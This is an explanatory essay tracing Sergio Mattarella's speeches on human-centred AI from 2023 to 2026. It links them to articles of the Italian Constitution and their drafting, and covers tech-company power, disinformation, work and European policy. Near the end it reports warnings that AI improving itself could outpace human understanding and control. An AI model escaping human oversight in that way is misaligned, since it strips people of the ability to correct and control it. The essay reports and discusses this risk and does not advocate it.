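# Sergio Mattarella on human-centred AI and the Italian Constitution, 2023–2026

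## The Italian presidency and the constitutional principles behind the speeches

Sergio Mattarella, President of the Italian Republic, has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly since December 2023, to audiences ranging from schoolchildren to other heads of state. His themes are the primacy of the human person, dignity, responsibility and democratic control over technology. Such ideas are usually called human-centred (or anthropocentric) AI, meaning AI that people develop and use to serve people, with human judgement and rights taking priority over the technology. Mattarella has never set out his version as a doctrine, so readers have to piece it together from his speeches. The Italian Constitution of 1948 underlies these speeches. Mattarella sometimes cites one of its articles himself, while in other cases a reader has made the connection.

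Mattarella comes from Palermo, where he taught parliamentary law. He sat in Parliament for 25 years, at first as a Christian Democrat, and then served as a judge of the Constitutional Court, which reviews whether laws comply with the Constitution. Parliament, sitting jointly with regional delegates, elected him president in 2015 and again in 2022. He is now in his second seven-year term.

### What an Italian president can do

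The government makes policy in Italy. The president is head of state and, under Article 87 of the Constitution, represents national unity. He appoints the prime minister, can dissolve Parliament, issues the government's decrees and promulgates laws by signing what Parliament has passed. His formal acts need a minister's countersignature. Under Article 74, he may send a law back to the two chambers once, with a message giving his reasons, but he must sign it if they pass it again. He can also try to exert influence by speaking publicly, though a speech from the Quirinale, the presidential palace in Rome, has no legal force.

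Mattarella discussed the president's role when he took questions from school students in Rome on 15 November 2024 (Consulta Online, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica alla cerimonia in occasione del venticinquesimo anniversario*, 2024). A student from Padua compared the president to an arbiter (the Italian word also means a referee) and asked whether he had ever struggled with a decision that went against his own ideas. Mattarella liked the comparison, which he had used in his 2015 inaugural speech, when he also asked the players to help. He told the students that an arbiter keeps his convictions but does not base his decisions on them. The arbiter presses every organ of the state to follow the rules and reminds each of the limits of its powers, so that nobody in the state has too much power. Mattarella also compared the president to a mechanic who gets the system running again when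 it jams, since constitutional rules cannot foresee everything.

Mattarella said he had several times promulgated a law he thought wrong, even ill-advised, because both chambers had approved it and he had a duty to sign. He allowed one exception, for a law that evidently conflicts with the Constitution. A doubt is not enough, because the Constitutional Court resolves doubts and a president who acted on them would usurp its role. Some people beg him to refuse a bad law, and others take his signature as agreement. In his view, both groups think as if the Albertine Statute were still in force. That charter of the old monarchy gave the king a share of the legislative power and let him withhold his consent.

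The test of evident unconstitutionality is Mattarella's reading of his powers, since Article 74 calls for a reasoned message but lists no grounds. Because he works by that test, his signature on Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on AI, is no evidence that he agrees with it. His speeches are better evidence of his views, though he holds back there too. When another student asked which policies would stop young Italians from leaving the country, he called the question a temptation he must resist, according to Consulta Online, because an answer would take him into matters that belong to Parliament and the government. A president who keeps to that limit will name values and dangers but rarely tell a legislature what to write.

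### The articles that matter

The *Costituzione della Repubblica italiana* came into force on 1 January 1948. Under Article 1, Italy is a democratic republic founded on work, and sovereignty belongs to the people, who exercise it in the forms and within the limits of the Constitution. Camera dei deputati's *I fondamenti della Costituzione repubblicana* (2023) documents the difficult drafting of both clauses. The left wanted a "republic of workers", but the phrase reminded moderates of the regimes the Soviet Union was then imposing on eastern Europe. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, found the compromise. He explained that founding the republic on work ruled out founding it on privilege, hereditary nobility or other people's labour. The draft of January 1947 had sovereignty "emanating" from the people. In the final text it "belongs" to them, which makes it harder to argue that they give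 it up permanently when they vote. The reference to limits keeps even a majority within the Constitution.

Article 4 gives every citizen a right to work, which the Republic must try to make effective, and a duty to contribute to the material or spiritual progress of society through an activity of their choice. Work is thus a way of belonging to the community as well as a source of income. Article 48 gives the vote to all adult citizens and requires that it be personal, equal, free and secret. In 1948 the threats to a free vote were pressure from employers, priests or party bosses, but the requirement now also has to cover voters being deceived online.

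Articles 2 and 3 concern the person. In Article 2 the Republic "recognises and guarantees" the inviolable rights of man, both as an individual and in the social groups where his personality develops, and in return requires people to fulfil duties of political, economic and social solidarity. The first paragraph of Article 3 gives citizens equal social dignity and equality before the law, regardless of sex, race, language, religion, political opinions or personal and social conditions. The second requires the Republic to remove the economic and social obstacles that limit freedom and equality in practice and so prevent the full development of the human person and the participation of all workers in the life of the country. The first paragraph continues a liberal tradition that the Camera dei deputati traces to the mid-nineteenth century, while the second broke with everything before it.

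Article 21 protects everyone's right to express their thoughts in speech, in writing and by any other means, and it frees the press from authorisation and censorship. At the November 2024 meeting, where AI also came up, Mattarella cited it as the guarantee of a right and duty "to inform and be informed". The public's right to be informed goes further than the article's wording, which covers speakers and publishers, but it is a well-established interpretation that the Constitutional Court has adopted. Mattarella argued for this right on the grounds that citizens can form an authentic opinion only if information is free, independent and plural.

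Most of these provisions set out what the state owes to people, but Article 41 deals with private firms. It says that private enterprise is free but may not run against social utility or harm safety, liberty or human dignity. Parliament added health and the environment to that list in 2022, a change that Flick (2025), a former president of the Constitutional Court, discusses in *La parola dal giardino dell'Eden all'intelligenza artificiale attraverso la torre di Babele*. Dignity was in the original text, so the Constitution has always treated it as a limit on what companies may do for profit.

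### Where the personalist principle came from

Articles 2 and 3 share an idea that jurists call the personalist principle, which holds that the person comes before the state and that the state exists to serve the person. The term does not appear in the Constitution, but the idea's history can be traced in the Constituent Assembly, which Italians elected on 2 June 1946, the same day they voted to abolish the monarchy.

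The Assembly entrusted the first draft to a commission of 75 members, and a subcommittee of 18 took on rights and duties. It had seven Christian Democrats, three Socialists, three Communists and five members from smaller groups. Vittoria Calabrò, a historian of political institutions, follows their argument session by session in a chapter written with the jurist Alessandro Morelli in *Divenire persona* (edited by Cerra, Mazzone and colleagues, 2024). The subcommittee had asked the Christian Democrat Giorgio La Pira and the Socialist Lelio Basso to report on the principles, and in September 1946 the two disagreed. La Pira, who had spent years studying Thomas Aquinas, put the person before the society organised as a state. Basso replied that neither the person nor the state came first, because nobody can exist as a person outside the society they live in.

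Giuseppe Dossetti, a Christian Democrat jurist, proposed a way to resolve the disagreement. He had resigned from his party's secretariat on 4 September, after a quarrel with its leaders and in order to concentrate on the Constitution, according to *Giuseppe Dossetti. Pensare, attuare e difendere la Costituzione* (2017). A few days later he put forward a motion on how to frame a declaration of rights. It excluded both a purely individualist approach and a totalitarian one, in which the state grants rights. Dossetti held that the only approach that fitted the historical moment was one that recognised the "substantial precedence" of the human person over the state and the state's purpose of serving the person. The motion also recognised that people are social by nature and complete one another, first of all in intermediate communities such as families and religious or professional bodies. This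 partly met Basso's position, since Dossetti did not see the person as the solitary individual that a Socialist had reason to distrust.

Members who shared no faith or philosophy could agree on this largely because of Fascism. They had all seen a state that claimed to be the source of its citizens' rights, and the commission's chairman, Meuccio Ruini, wrote in his report that after so much savagery people felt the need to reaffirm that human relations must be humane. The idea also drew on more than one tradition. The Camera dei deputati traces Article 2 equally to the French Catholic philosophers Jacques Maritain and Emmanuel Mounier, whose ideas the younger Catholic members had absorbed, and to the older liberal concern to protect the individual from public power. The left obtained duties of solidarity and the promise in Article 3 to remove material obstacles.

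The drafters also took much of the theology out. Dossetti himself urged La Pira and Basso to set aside their ideological premises and agree on a text. Their joint draft of 11 September spoke of "inalienable and sacred" rights. One Christian Democrat thought "inalienable" sounded commercial and wanted "natural" instead. Palmiro Togliatti, the Communist leader, got "liberty" added beside autonomy and dignity. By January 1947 the commission had removed the verb "recognises", so that the Republic only "guaranteed" rights. The verb came back in March, when a group made up mostly of Christian Democrats and a group of Communists tabled identical amendments. The January draft had called the principles behind the rights "sacred and inviolable"; the amendments dropped "sacred" and applied "inviolable" to the rights themselves. The verb "recognises" matters because a state can only recognise what already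 exists, and Mattarella singled it out in 2023.

Aldo Moro, the future prime minister, presented the new wording on 24 March 1947. He argued that a democratic state guarantees the rights of people in the associations they freely form as well as those of the isolated individual, who is an abstraction. In *Aldo Moro, l'alba della Repubblica*, he also defends the broader idea of putting such principles into a legal text. He considers a "largely moral and human" appeal necessary because the Assembly was building a new state, and a state is a basic form of human solidarity.

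Not everybody was persuaded. The Socialist Giovanni Lombardi called solidarity an empty name as long as there were social classes. Leo Valiani wanted the article to make clear that the general interest of society outranks every particular interest, nearly the reverse of Dossetti's ordering. Ireneo Vinciguerra complained that the text proclaimed rights without securing them. The Assembly still approved Article 2, to applause. Its members had agreed on how the state must treat people, but not on why people are owed that treatment. La Pira based it on man's orientation towards God, and a Communist certainly did not. Leaving that question open probably made the agreement possible, and it means that a present-day speaker can appeal to the primacy of the person without declaring a creed.

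Morelli, in his part of the chapter in Cerra and colleagues, describes the principle as a presumption that inviolable rights take precedence over other social interests. Only extraordinary circumstances can overturn this presumption. A court or legislature that accepts it cannot give efficiency or economic growth the same weight as personal freedom. Morelli adds that the principle is now open to dispute, and he blames populist readings of the Constitution, which give the will of the majority more weight than the text allows.

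### Applying the articles to AI

The Constitution does not mention artificial intelligence, so applying these articles to it is a matter of interpretation. In *La dimensione costituzionale dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Negri (2026) writes that some Italian jurists reinterpret the existing principles, while others propose new ones, such as that a human should be able to intervene in any automated decision.

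In *Human in the loop*, for example, Martire (2024) rereads the Constitution for protection against manipulation. An AI system that filters a person's news can steer that person's choices without prohibitions or physical force. Martire argues that the liberal tradition offers little help because liberal thinkers assumed that no power could reach into the mind, and so saw no need to protect it. He identifies two constitutional articles that could now protect the mind.

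A right to mental freedom could rest on Article 2 or Article 13 of the Constitution. In a 1991 judgment the Constitutional Court derived the protection of individual conscience from the inviolable rights in Article 2, and called conscience the deepest legal reflection of human dignity. Article 13 protects personal liberty, most obviously against arrest and physical restraint, but in 1962 the Court extended it to moral liberty in cases where one person falls totally under another's power. A right based on Article 13 could be restricted only on the basis of a statute and by order of a judge, safeguards that Article 2 does not provide.

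Either way, somebody has to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion. In 1981 the Court struck down the crime of *plagio*, which meant reducing another person to total subjection, because judges had no reliable way to separate lawful persuasion from suggestion. Martire doubts that science has supplied one since, at least outside extreme cases. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) nevertheless prohibits systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Martire finds the ban very clear on paper but is waiting to see whether it works.

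## 2023 to 2025: the person, the citizen and the power of technology companies

Mattarella's first long treatment of AI appears to be his speech at the Quirinale on 20 December 2023, during the exchange of Christmas greetings with leaders of the state institutions, political parties and civil society. Mattarella (2023) began *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella in occasione della cerimonia* with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, that year's floods and widening inequality. He counted AI among the forces that had brought history to a turning point, and thought the change was deeper, faster and more global than the first industrial revolution.

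Mattarella said AI was already helping doctors to diagnose and treat diseases that had seemed incurable, and that it could help with energy, farming and hunger. He was less sure about jobs. Recent studies predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, could automate a large share of existing jobs at least in part. He said new jobs would certainly appear, but called their number and level "absolutely unpredictable". He did not see this as a reason to refuse the technology, but he saw a growing need to retrain workers in shrinking sectors and find them other work.

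Mattarella then turned to the power of technology companies. He said that a few multinationals in practice control the most advanced technologies. They hold enormous amounts of personal data, some of it obtained by trickery, and can influence markets, including what they call the market of politics. He granted that such firms will probably always be large, since very few organisations can supply the skills, data, infrastructure and money. He wanted "not obstacles but rules" to protect citizens and prevent a handful of groups from shaping everyone's life and democracy itself.

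He considered the matter urgent mainly because AI can be used to deceive people. People can already doctor statements and films in ways that are hard to notice, and with AI they can produce credible scenes that are wholly false. If citizens can no longer tell what is real, he argued, they lose their critical judgement, and with it the freedom that underlies all their rights. He asked his audience to imagine the world of Orwell's *1984* with these tools in the hands of a twentieth-century dictatorship. He expected the technology companies to resist regulation, because they had shown more than once that they meant to dictate rules rather than follow them. He welcomed the European institutions' "recent initiative" on AI, presumably the AI Act, whose main terms negotiators had settled earlier that month.

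Mattarella's complaint extended beyond AI to wealthy people and companies that avoid nearly all tax, private militias that fight wars, and "oligarchs" who compete over satellites, space missions and social media platforms. In each case he saw private groups escaping public control. He said that choices affecting social life and freedom belong to politics and representative institutions.

Eleven days later he addressed the country on television. Mattarella (2023), in *Messaggio di fine anno del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, gave AI only a few lines, including one that newspapers still quote. He said the revolution must "remain human", meaning that it must stay within a tradition of civilisation that treats the person, and the person's dignity, as an indispensable pillar. He also told viewers that the country's direction is decided by the free vote, not by answering polls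 or being on social media. He wanted freedom to be safe from anyone who controls AI, or holds power, and presumes to steer public feeling.

His remark about the verb "recognises" comes from the same message. He took the verb to mean that rights come before the state, and also drew from it the idea that a democracy depends first of all on its capacity to listen. He then listed people to listen to, such as old people afraid of burdening their families and students who cannot afford rent in university cities. He turned to technology only after that, describing it as a change whose speed and direction a listening society should notice. He did not argue that evening that Article 2 limits what AI companies may do, but a reader could make that argument from what he said, since rights that come before the state presumably also come before a company's product.

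Neither December speech cites an article of the Constitution by number, so the links drawn here are interpretations. The passage on jobs most obviously relates to Article 4. Mattarella's warning that "the foundations of citizens' sovereignty" were at stake is close to the wording of Article 1. His remark about the vote fits Article 48 if a deceived voter does not vote freely.

On 1 January 2024 he wrote to Pope Francis, who had chosen AI and peace as the theme of the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace. In *Message to celebrate the 57th World Day of Peace*, Mattarella also warned of ever more destructive weapons and asked for global governance to ensure that human beings control the technology, "not the other way round". He wrote that conscience enlightens human intelligence but not artificial intelligence, and he based human dignity partly on humanity's unique character "in the context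 of Creation". On television the night before, he had based it on a tradition of civilisation. The Constituent Assembly had left open why the person comes first, and Mattarella seems to use that freedom to choose grounds that suit his audience.

### What he had already told the industrialists

He had made the constitutional argument about technology companies three months earlier, without mentioning AI, at the 15 September 2023 assembly of Confindustria, the main Italian employers' federation. In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella all'Assemblea Generale di Confindustria*, Mattarella (2023) said that a fundamental principle of democracy is to avoid the concentration of power, for the sake of everyone's freedom. He applied this to companies as much as to institutions, and called the fight against monopolies an important part of it.

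Here he did cite articles of the Constitution. He took the freedom of private enterprise in Article 41 to mean that nobody needs "royal patents" any longer to practise a trade or open a business, because the Republic has moved the power to choose from the sovereign to the citizen. He quoted Article 3 on removing obstacles to equality, which he thought concerned companies too, and Article 2 on the duties of solidarity. He said the Constitution centres on the rights of the human person, not those of a supposed *homo oeconomicus*. He then warned against entrepreneurs who behave like absolute rulers, and named the "Over the top" giants, a trade term for companies that sell their services over the internet. They often claim to be *legibus soluti*, released from the laws, as absolute monarchs once did.

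Mattarella referred to the constitutional articles in September without mentioning AI, and when he spoke about AI in December he did not mention the articles. Connecting the two is a small step, since many of the companies are the same, but he left that to others in his main speeches of the next two years.

### Who sets the rules

Mattarella (2024) spoke about AI largely in questions in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di apertura*, his speech opening a festival of the Italian regions in Bari on 20 October. He asked which decisions must stay firmly in human hands and which people can delegate to a supercomputer, and whether a machine could replace a doctor treating the sick or a judge writing a judgment. His only answer was that every person and every situation in life is unrepeatable. Presumably he meant that a system trained on past cases may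 miss whatever is peculiar to the present one. This is a stronger objection to replacing doctors than to giving them better tools, and he praised telemedicine for bringing treatment to poorer countries.

He said the first question was who should make the rules that protect citizens' freedom. He pointed to the European Union and its declaration on digital rights and principles, rather than to platform owners and their "unilateral declarations of good intentions", which he plainly thought inadequate. The EU declaration was an awkward example because it is also a statement of political intent with no binding force. The AI Act, in force since August, would have been a better one. He also wanted global rules and AI that served everyone, "above all the weakest". He said equality should be the first value in both the digital and the ecological transition. The second paragraph of Article 3 also supports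 equality, though he did not mention it in Bari.

A month earlier, the Cotec symposium of 20 September 2024 in Las Palmas had addressed technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or of the EU to develop and govern the technologies it depends on. Mattarella (2024), in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al XVII Simposio Cotec Europa*, observed that the most advanced and widely used generative AI programs were American and that Europe was unlikely to offer alternatives in the medium term. He worried about uniformity, because developers tend to use English-language ("Anglo-Saxon") databases and other cultures may therefore count for little in the answers people receive. He asked what type of person these systems propose, and with what ethical values. On this point he thought technological sovereignty and cultural identity tend to coincide. He praised the AI Act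 as the first legal framework of its kind, but a law against dangerous uses does not by itself increase the amount of Italian or Portuguese in a model's training data.

### Users, citizens and machines that are not neutral

Mattarella came closest to setting out a theory when he met school students in November 2024. One student asked how to turn the mass of digital information into real knowledge. According to Consulta Online, he answered that being able to type or use a search engine does not mean that someone has mastered the tools. He said people also need knowledge about how the world works, partly to avoid "manipulative traps". He called this a democratic right and said it distinguishes a citizen from a mere user.

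He did not define "user" or "citizen", but their meanings can be inferred from his other answers. A user takes what a service supplies and leaves data behind. Algorithms then use the data to draw people into closed circles of opinion, where they meet little that contradicts them. His examples were people who believe the earth is flat and the return of measles now that vaccination has fallen below the safe level. A citizen can use the same phone and services, but knows enough to judge what comes through them and to take part in common decisions. Mattarella gave so much weight to schools and newspapers because the difference lies in what a person understands and can do.

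This time he made the constitutional link himself, by citing Article 21. He wanted rules to protect citizens from deliberately falsified news, but he also told the students that there is no Ministry of Truth. These positions are hard to reconcile, because someone has to decide what is false before a rule can apply. Mattarella gave that task to journalists, whom he called "certifiers of truth", although they do not control what platforms show their users.

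Another student asked whether AI would make everyone think alike. Mattarella had gone back to a text he remembered from school, one of the *Operette morali* that the poet Giacomo Leopardi wrote in 1824. In it, an imaginary academy of satirists announces a competition to build the perfect friend, the ideal woman and the virtuous man. Mattarella read it as an early warning about conformism, alienation and dehumanisation in the literal sense. This fits the student's question, because a friend built to specification would bring no surprises. But Leopardi's academy wants artificial friends because it has given up on curing the faults of real ones, so he was mocking people at least as much as machines.

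Mattarella then disputed the common belief that computers are neutral and that everything depends on how people use them. He said this is true of a moped, which a person can ride after getting a licence and studying the highway code. With computers, the result depends on how somebody built the "way of reasoning", so people need to know something about that even to ask good questions. The concern was the same in Las Palmas, where the bias came from the training data.

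The point is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with something else he often says. In Bari he said that science always brings both progress and the risk of perverse uses, and that the choice lies with people. He told the students much the same a minute after mentioning the moped. The two statements are compatible only if the people choosing include the makers, and he did speak of the conscience of those who use discoveries and of those "who organise them". But in that case educating users cannot be enough. A student who understands that a chatbot has a built-in slant still cannot remove it, and may be unable to find out what it is. Even developers cannot fully trace how a model trained on data reaches an answer. The argument supports duties for companies, such as testing and disclosure, more than it supports media literacy. Mattarella dwelt on literacy in this talk, perhaps because he was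 speaking to students.

### Feudal lords and chartered companies

From the end of 2024 his language about technology companies grew harsher, and most of it was not about AI. In a speech on 17 December, which the Quirinale printed with his *Messaggio di fine anno del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, Mattarella (2024) warned of a few people who hold vast capital, technological power and data, "the new oil of the digital age". He insisted that he meant several people, not just one, as some had supposed. He argued that the modern state rests on a monopoly of military force and of money, that private financial powers now challenge both, and that only solid democratic institutions can hold back these "usurpers of sovereignty". He mentioned AI once, near the end, as an extraordinary opportunity for the young provided that they do not lose the measure of their humanity.

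On 5 February 2025, Mattarella received an honorary doctorate in Marseille and spoke about the international order. In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla Cerimonia di consegna dell'onorificenza*, Mattarella (2025) described "neo-feudal lords of the Third millennium" who hope to be given lordships over cyberspace and outer space, which are common goods. He cited Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states from appropriating outer space, although his targets were private owners.

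Mattarella did not mention AI in Marseille, but some readers think he did. La Voce di New York's *Mattarella a Marsiglia l'intelligenza artificiale tuteli la dignità umana* (2025) credited him with a long argument there about AI, jobs, fake videos and tax havens. None of it is in the official text, but nearly all of it matches the speeches of December 2023, including the idea that the revolution must remain human.

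Mattarella also spoke about companies in general in *Video message from the President of the Republic Sergio Mattarella*, sent on 6 September 2025 to the Ambrosetti Forum, a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Cernobbio. He called on Europe to help establish rules that bring global corporations back to the common good, and described them as "practically novel Companies of the Indies" that claim powers they think states should not exercise. This comparison is better than the feudal one, because the Dutch and English East India companies kept armies and minted coins, the two powers he had worried about the previous December. They also held government charters, so their power grew with official help. Mattarella seems to have had this in mind, since he feared the mixture of corporate ambition with the "neo-imperialist drive" of certain governments. In Marseille he had likewise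 called the new lords corsairs in search of letters patent. Two years earlier he had told Confindustria that free enterprise under Article 41 began where royal patents ended. The later speeches therefore fit naturally under Article 41, but he did not cite it in either.

Mattarella spoke about AI itself in October 2025, at a meeting of European presidents in Tallinn. According to ANSA's *Mattarella warns of spread of fake news*, he said that AI still held many unknowns and that people were using it more every day to spread disinformation and manipulate opinion. He also said that cyber attacks using AI were growing exponentially, and that more and more of them targeted institutions and critical infrastructure.

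### Limits on power, and European champions

While attacking concentrated power, Mattarella also asked Europe to build large technology companies. In Las Palmas he noted that only four of the world's fifty most important technology companies were European, and he called for European "champions" able to compete on equal terms. At the next Cotec symposium, in Coimbra on 14 May 2025, he listed generative AI with robotics, quantum computers and biotechnology among the technologies that need investment on a continental scale (Mattarella, 2025, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al XVIII Simposio Cotec Europa*). This was his only reference to AI in a speech that otherwise dealt with competitiveness, the single market and common defence.

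Mattarella's criticism of large technology companies may be compatible with his support for European champions. In his December 2023 speech, he accepted that the leading firms are bound to be big but complained that they escape the rules. If his objection is to power without public control, a huge European company that pays its taxes and obeys the AI Act is no threat. He may also have had in mind something closer to Galileo than to a European Google. In Las Palmas he called the champions an "expression of shared sovereignty", and his examples of European success were mostly joint or public projects: the Ariane rocket, the Galileo satellites, the GSM standard for mobile phones and publicly owned supercomputers. He also ruled out protectionism, which would have sheltered a champion from competition.

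Neither answer fully addresses the concern he raised with Confindustria, where he treated concentration itself as the danger and fighting monopolies as part of the remedy. A company can obey the law and still become too powerful, and one that held most Europeans' data could influence their politics as easily from Milan as from California. He has said that only an "extremely small number" of organisations can afford to work at the frontier of this technology, and a European champion in AI would have to become one of them. He has not said how large it might grow, or what should happen if it began to dictate terms to governments.

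Both wishes appear in his speech to the institutions on 19 December 2025, which the Quirinale published with his *Messaggio di fine anno del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (Mattarella, 2025). He again described enormous financial and technological resources in very few hands, at the expense of the institutions that represent citizens. Later he said that Europe seemed to have fallen behind in AI and could aim for an autonomous role. He said that the EU countries together have the resources to build a model of AI that is original, transparent, secure and attentive to rights, but he did not say who would own it.

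## 2026: work, the lost authority of states and the human future

Mattarella wrote an article for the thirtieth anniversary of *Il Foglio*, an opinion newspaper first published in January 1996. In it he listed AI among the challenges to liberal democracies, together with fake news and the ownership of new media by a few. Blitz Quotidiano quotes his fear that uniform global communication, steered by interests, could replace pluralism. He had also expressed a fear of uniformity in his Las Palmas remarks, but there he blamed English-language training data, whereas here he blamed media ownership. He saw journalists as the counterweight because they prompt citizens to think critically and choose freely.

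That summer he was blunter at the Ventaglio, a yearly ceremony at the Quirinale with the parliamentary press. According to 9colonne, he spoke of machine-produced "clones of news" that spread endlessly online without anyone checking them, and he asked whether information exists without journalists. He said news is not a caricature of Dolly the sheep. He seems to object to the lack of checking, since a newspaper can publish a machine-drafted text that an editor has verified. He also asked for full implementation of the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on editorial independence and media pluralism.

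On 10 March the University of Florence gave Mattarella an honorary degree for the 150th anniversary of its school of political science. In his speech, he said that technology and finance companies now dominate the world stage and want to act outside the rules of states and supranational bodies. He granted that such powers are not entirely new, but he saw something new in their claim to tear down the commitments that states had made after the Second World War. He also said that the Constitution's framers had promoted a free economy directed towards social utility, which is close to the wording of Article 41, but he did not apply the idea to these companies.

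Mattarella ended with Alexis de Tocqueville. Silvano Tosi, who taught at the school, wrote in 1957 that Tocqueville had foreseen a despotism with a philanthropic face that watches over individuals like a guardian and keeps them in perpetual childhood. Mattarella asked his audience not to let this happen. He did not say he meant AI, but he had discussed it a few minutes earlier, and a service that makes more and more of its users' decisions would fit the description.

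For Republic Day, 2 June 2026, the public broadcaster Rai showed a conversation between Mattarella and people under 35. He called AI the greatest development of our time and said that humanity stood at a crossroads over its use, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mattarella* (2026). He wanted national and European rules, and global ones for some matters. He said this was difficult because very few companies hold the tools and they reject rules and oversight.

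Mattarella criticised the "privatisation of public powers", a narrower complaint than the one in the newspaper's subheading, which has him opposing the "privatisation" of AI for profit. He objected to private companies having power over people's lives and freedom, which public authorities exist to protect, and using that power only for gain. He did not object to companies earning money from AI, most of which they built. Presumably he had in mind that a company answers mainly to its owners, while a government answers to voters and courts for what it does to people's freedom.

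### Venice, 17 June

The Cotec symposium met in Venice two weeks later to discuss work in the age of AI. King Felipe VI of Spain, the Portuguese president, António José Seguro, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, attended. Mattarella's speech, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, was his fullest treatment of AI that year. He said that earlier technological revolutions mostly affected manual and repetitive work, whereas generative AI also affects writing, analysis, design, advice and support for decisions. He expected some jobs to disappear, and he expected changes in what people contribute to a product and in what that contribution means.

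He then asked what values guide the computers behind AI and what goals people programmed them to pursue. He did not answer, but said in his next sentence that in a free society the rule for everyone is responsibility, or having to give an account of oneself. He did not explain the link, but he probably meant that whoever chooses a machine's values and goals must answer for them. Good values alone would not meet this demand, because a company could choose excellent ones and still be unaccountable if nobody outside it could examine them or make it change course.

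The word "programmed" suits ordinary software better than trained AI models, which even their makers cannot fully explain. Those makers can still be held accountable, just as drug makers must test their products and answer for the harm they cause, even when nobody fully understands how a drug works.

Mattarella described AI as an accelerator for those who already have capital, energy, infrastructure, data and advanced skills. He feared it would widen inequality both within countries and between them. Energy was a new addition, as in 2023 he had named only skills, data, infrastructure and money. Retraining, his main answer in 2023, can improve workers' skills but can't give them the other advantages. A small country that educates its engineers well faces the same limit.

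He then discussed the private firms that have entered domains, starting with space, that until recently belonged to states and treaty organisations. He said these firms have become so powerful that they claim to disregard or sweep away every rule. He called them would-be actors of "imponderable legitimacy" and saw their rise as an open question of sovereignty that affects both the security of society and the rights of citizens.

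Mattarella explained those rights with a medieval maxim. He said that eight hundred years ago a brilliant Italian jurist, whom he did not name, broke the absolute power of the states of the time with the words *Quilibet in domo sua dicitur rex* (anyone counts as king in their own house). He translated "king" as "sovereign" and added that people are sovereign only in their own house, not in other people's houses or in common spaces. He therefore uses the maxim both to protect citizens' homes from the powerful and to argue that owning a business does not make companies sovereign over their users or over outer space.

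A platform owner could reply that the platform is the company's house and the users are guests. The maxim cannot settle whether a service through which millions of people get their news is a house or a common space. Article 41 is more useful here because it lets the law protect liberty and dignity from a business even on the company's own premises, but Mattarella did not mention it. The maxim also differs from popular sovereignty under Article 1, which the people hold together.

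Mattarella also said that 99% of the world's population are merely passive users of the new technologies, while only a few people understand how they work or can take part in programming them. He gave no source, and the figure cannot be exact, since many people have no internet connection and don't use these tools. With it, he put a number on the distinction between user and citizen that he had drawn for the students in 2024. He had just said that one purpose of governing AI is to make citizens more aware and therefore freer, and he wanted the trend towards passive use reversed urgently.

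Understanding the mechanisms is a demanding standard, though. Few people can check a drug trial or a bridge design, but this does not make them less free as long as someone competent and independent checks for them. If the same is true of AI, a country needs experts who work for the public more than it needs every citizen to learn programming.

Mattarella was direct with the European Union by his standards. He said it had to make the leap from stating principles to taking concrete decisions. Governments had discussed strategies enough, he argued, and should drop the timidity and reservations that were holding back common action. He considered rules necessary but said the EU now had to put policies into operation. He did not say which decisions he wanted, perhaps because he limits how far he goes in telling governments what to do. The most likely candidate is investment on a continental scale,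 which he had asked for in Coimbra a year earlier.

### The encyclical and the Constitution

Pope Leo XIV had recently published *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching). Mattarella took from it the principle that AI must respect every person's abilities and not reduce anyone to a marginal part of an automated process. He quoted the pope's statement that work "remains a fundamental dimension of human experience". Work, in the pope's view, supports people and also lets them express themselves, form relationships and contribute to the community.

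Mattarella had already expressed this view on 30 April, at a Labour Day celebration in the museum of the scooter maker Piaggio. He said there that work shapes who people are and helps them to put down roots, as Giornale l'Irpinia's *1° Maggio, Mattarella* (2026) reports. The idea is also in Articles 1 and 4 of the Constitution. Mattarella cited neither article in Venice, so the connection is an interpretation, though an obvious one given that the meeting was about work.

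The encyclical and Article 4 of the Constitution both treat work as a way of taking part in a community, as well as a source of income. If AI took over many jobs and the state paid everyone who lost one a comfortable income, an economist who cares only about living standards might consider the problem solved, but neither text supports that conclusion. A defender of the payment would answer that people can take part without a job, by caring for relatives or volunteering. Article 4 allows for this because it refers to an "activity or function" of the citizen's choice.

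Catholic teaching puts the person first because God created human beings in his image, while Article 2 of the Constitution leaves the reason open. In Venice, Mattarella was speaking to a secular audience, and the sentence he quoted from the pope, on work, does not depend on the theology. He had himself appealed to Creation in January 2024, when he was writing to Pope Francis.

The two texts also differ in legal force. Under Article 7 of the Constitution, state and Church are each independent and sovereign in their own order, so an encyclical can persuade Italian legislators but cannot bind them. Article 4 binds the Republic, although nobody can use it to claim a particular job in court. Within limits, the Constitution lets elected representatives choose the means. Even if they accept an encyclical's account of what work is for, they still have to decide matters such as how much to tax a company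 that automates.

### The September warnings

On 14 September Mattarella wrote to Leo XIV for the pope's 71st birthday. The letter, quoted in Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026), describes a troubled period marked by force, contempt for rules and growing injustice. Mattarella wrote that new technologies open up unheard-of possibilities but also risk endangering "the centrality of the human being" and widening existing social and economic disparities.

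Sky TG24 presented the letter alongside news from California. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development. He wrote that AI could now improve itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement, and that this process, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead rival companies, supported him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just announced his resignation and accused the company of playing down the existential risk AI poses to humanity.

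The next day Mattarella received a delegation from the World Jurist Association and the World Law Foundation at the Quirinale. il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments and international institutions to recover their "lost authority" over private bodies with immense financial and technological power, which operate outside any rule or public purpose. He hoped states would feel a duty to hand the future to the new generations and not to machinery that could take it from them.

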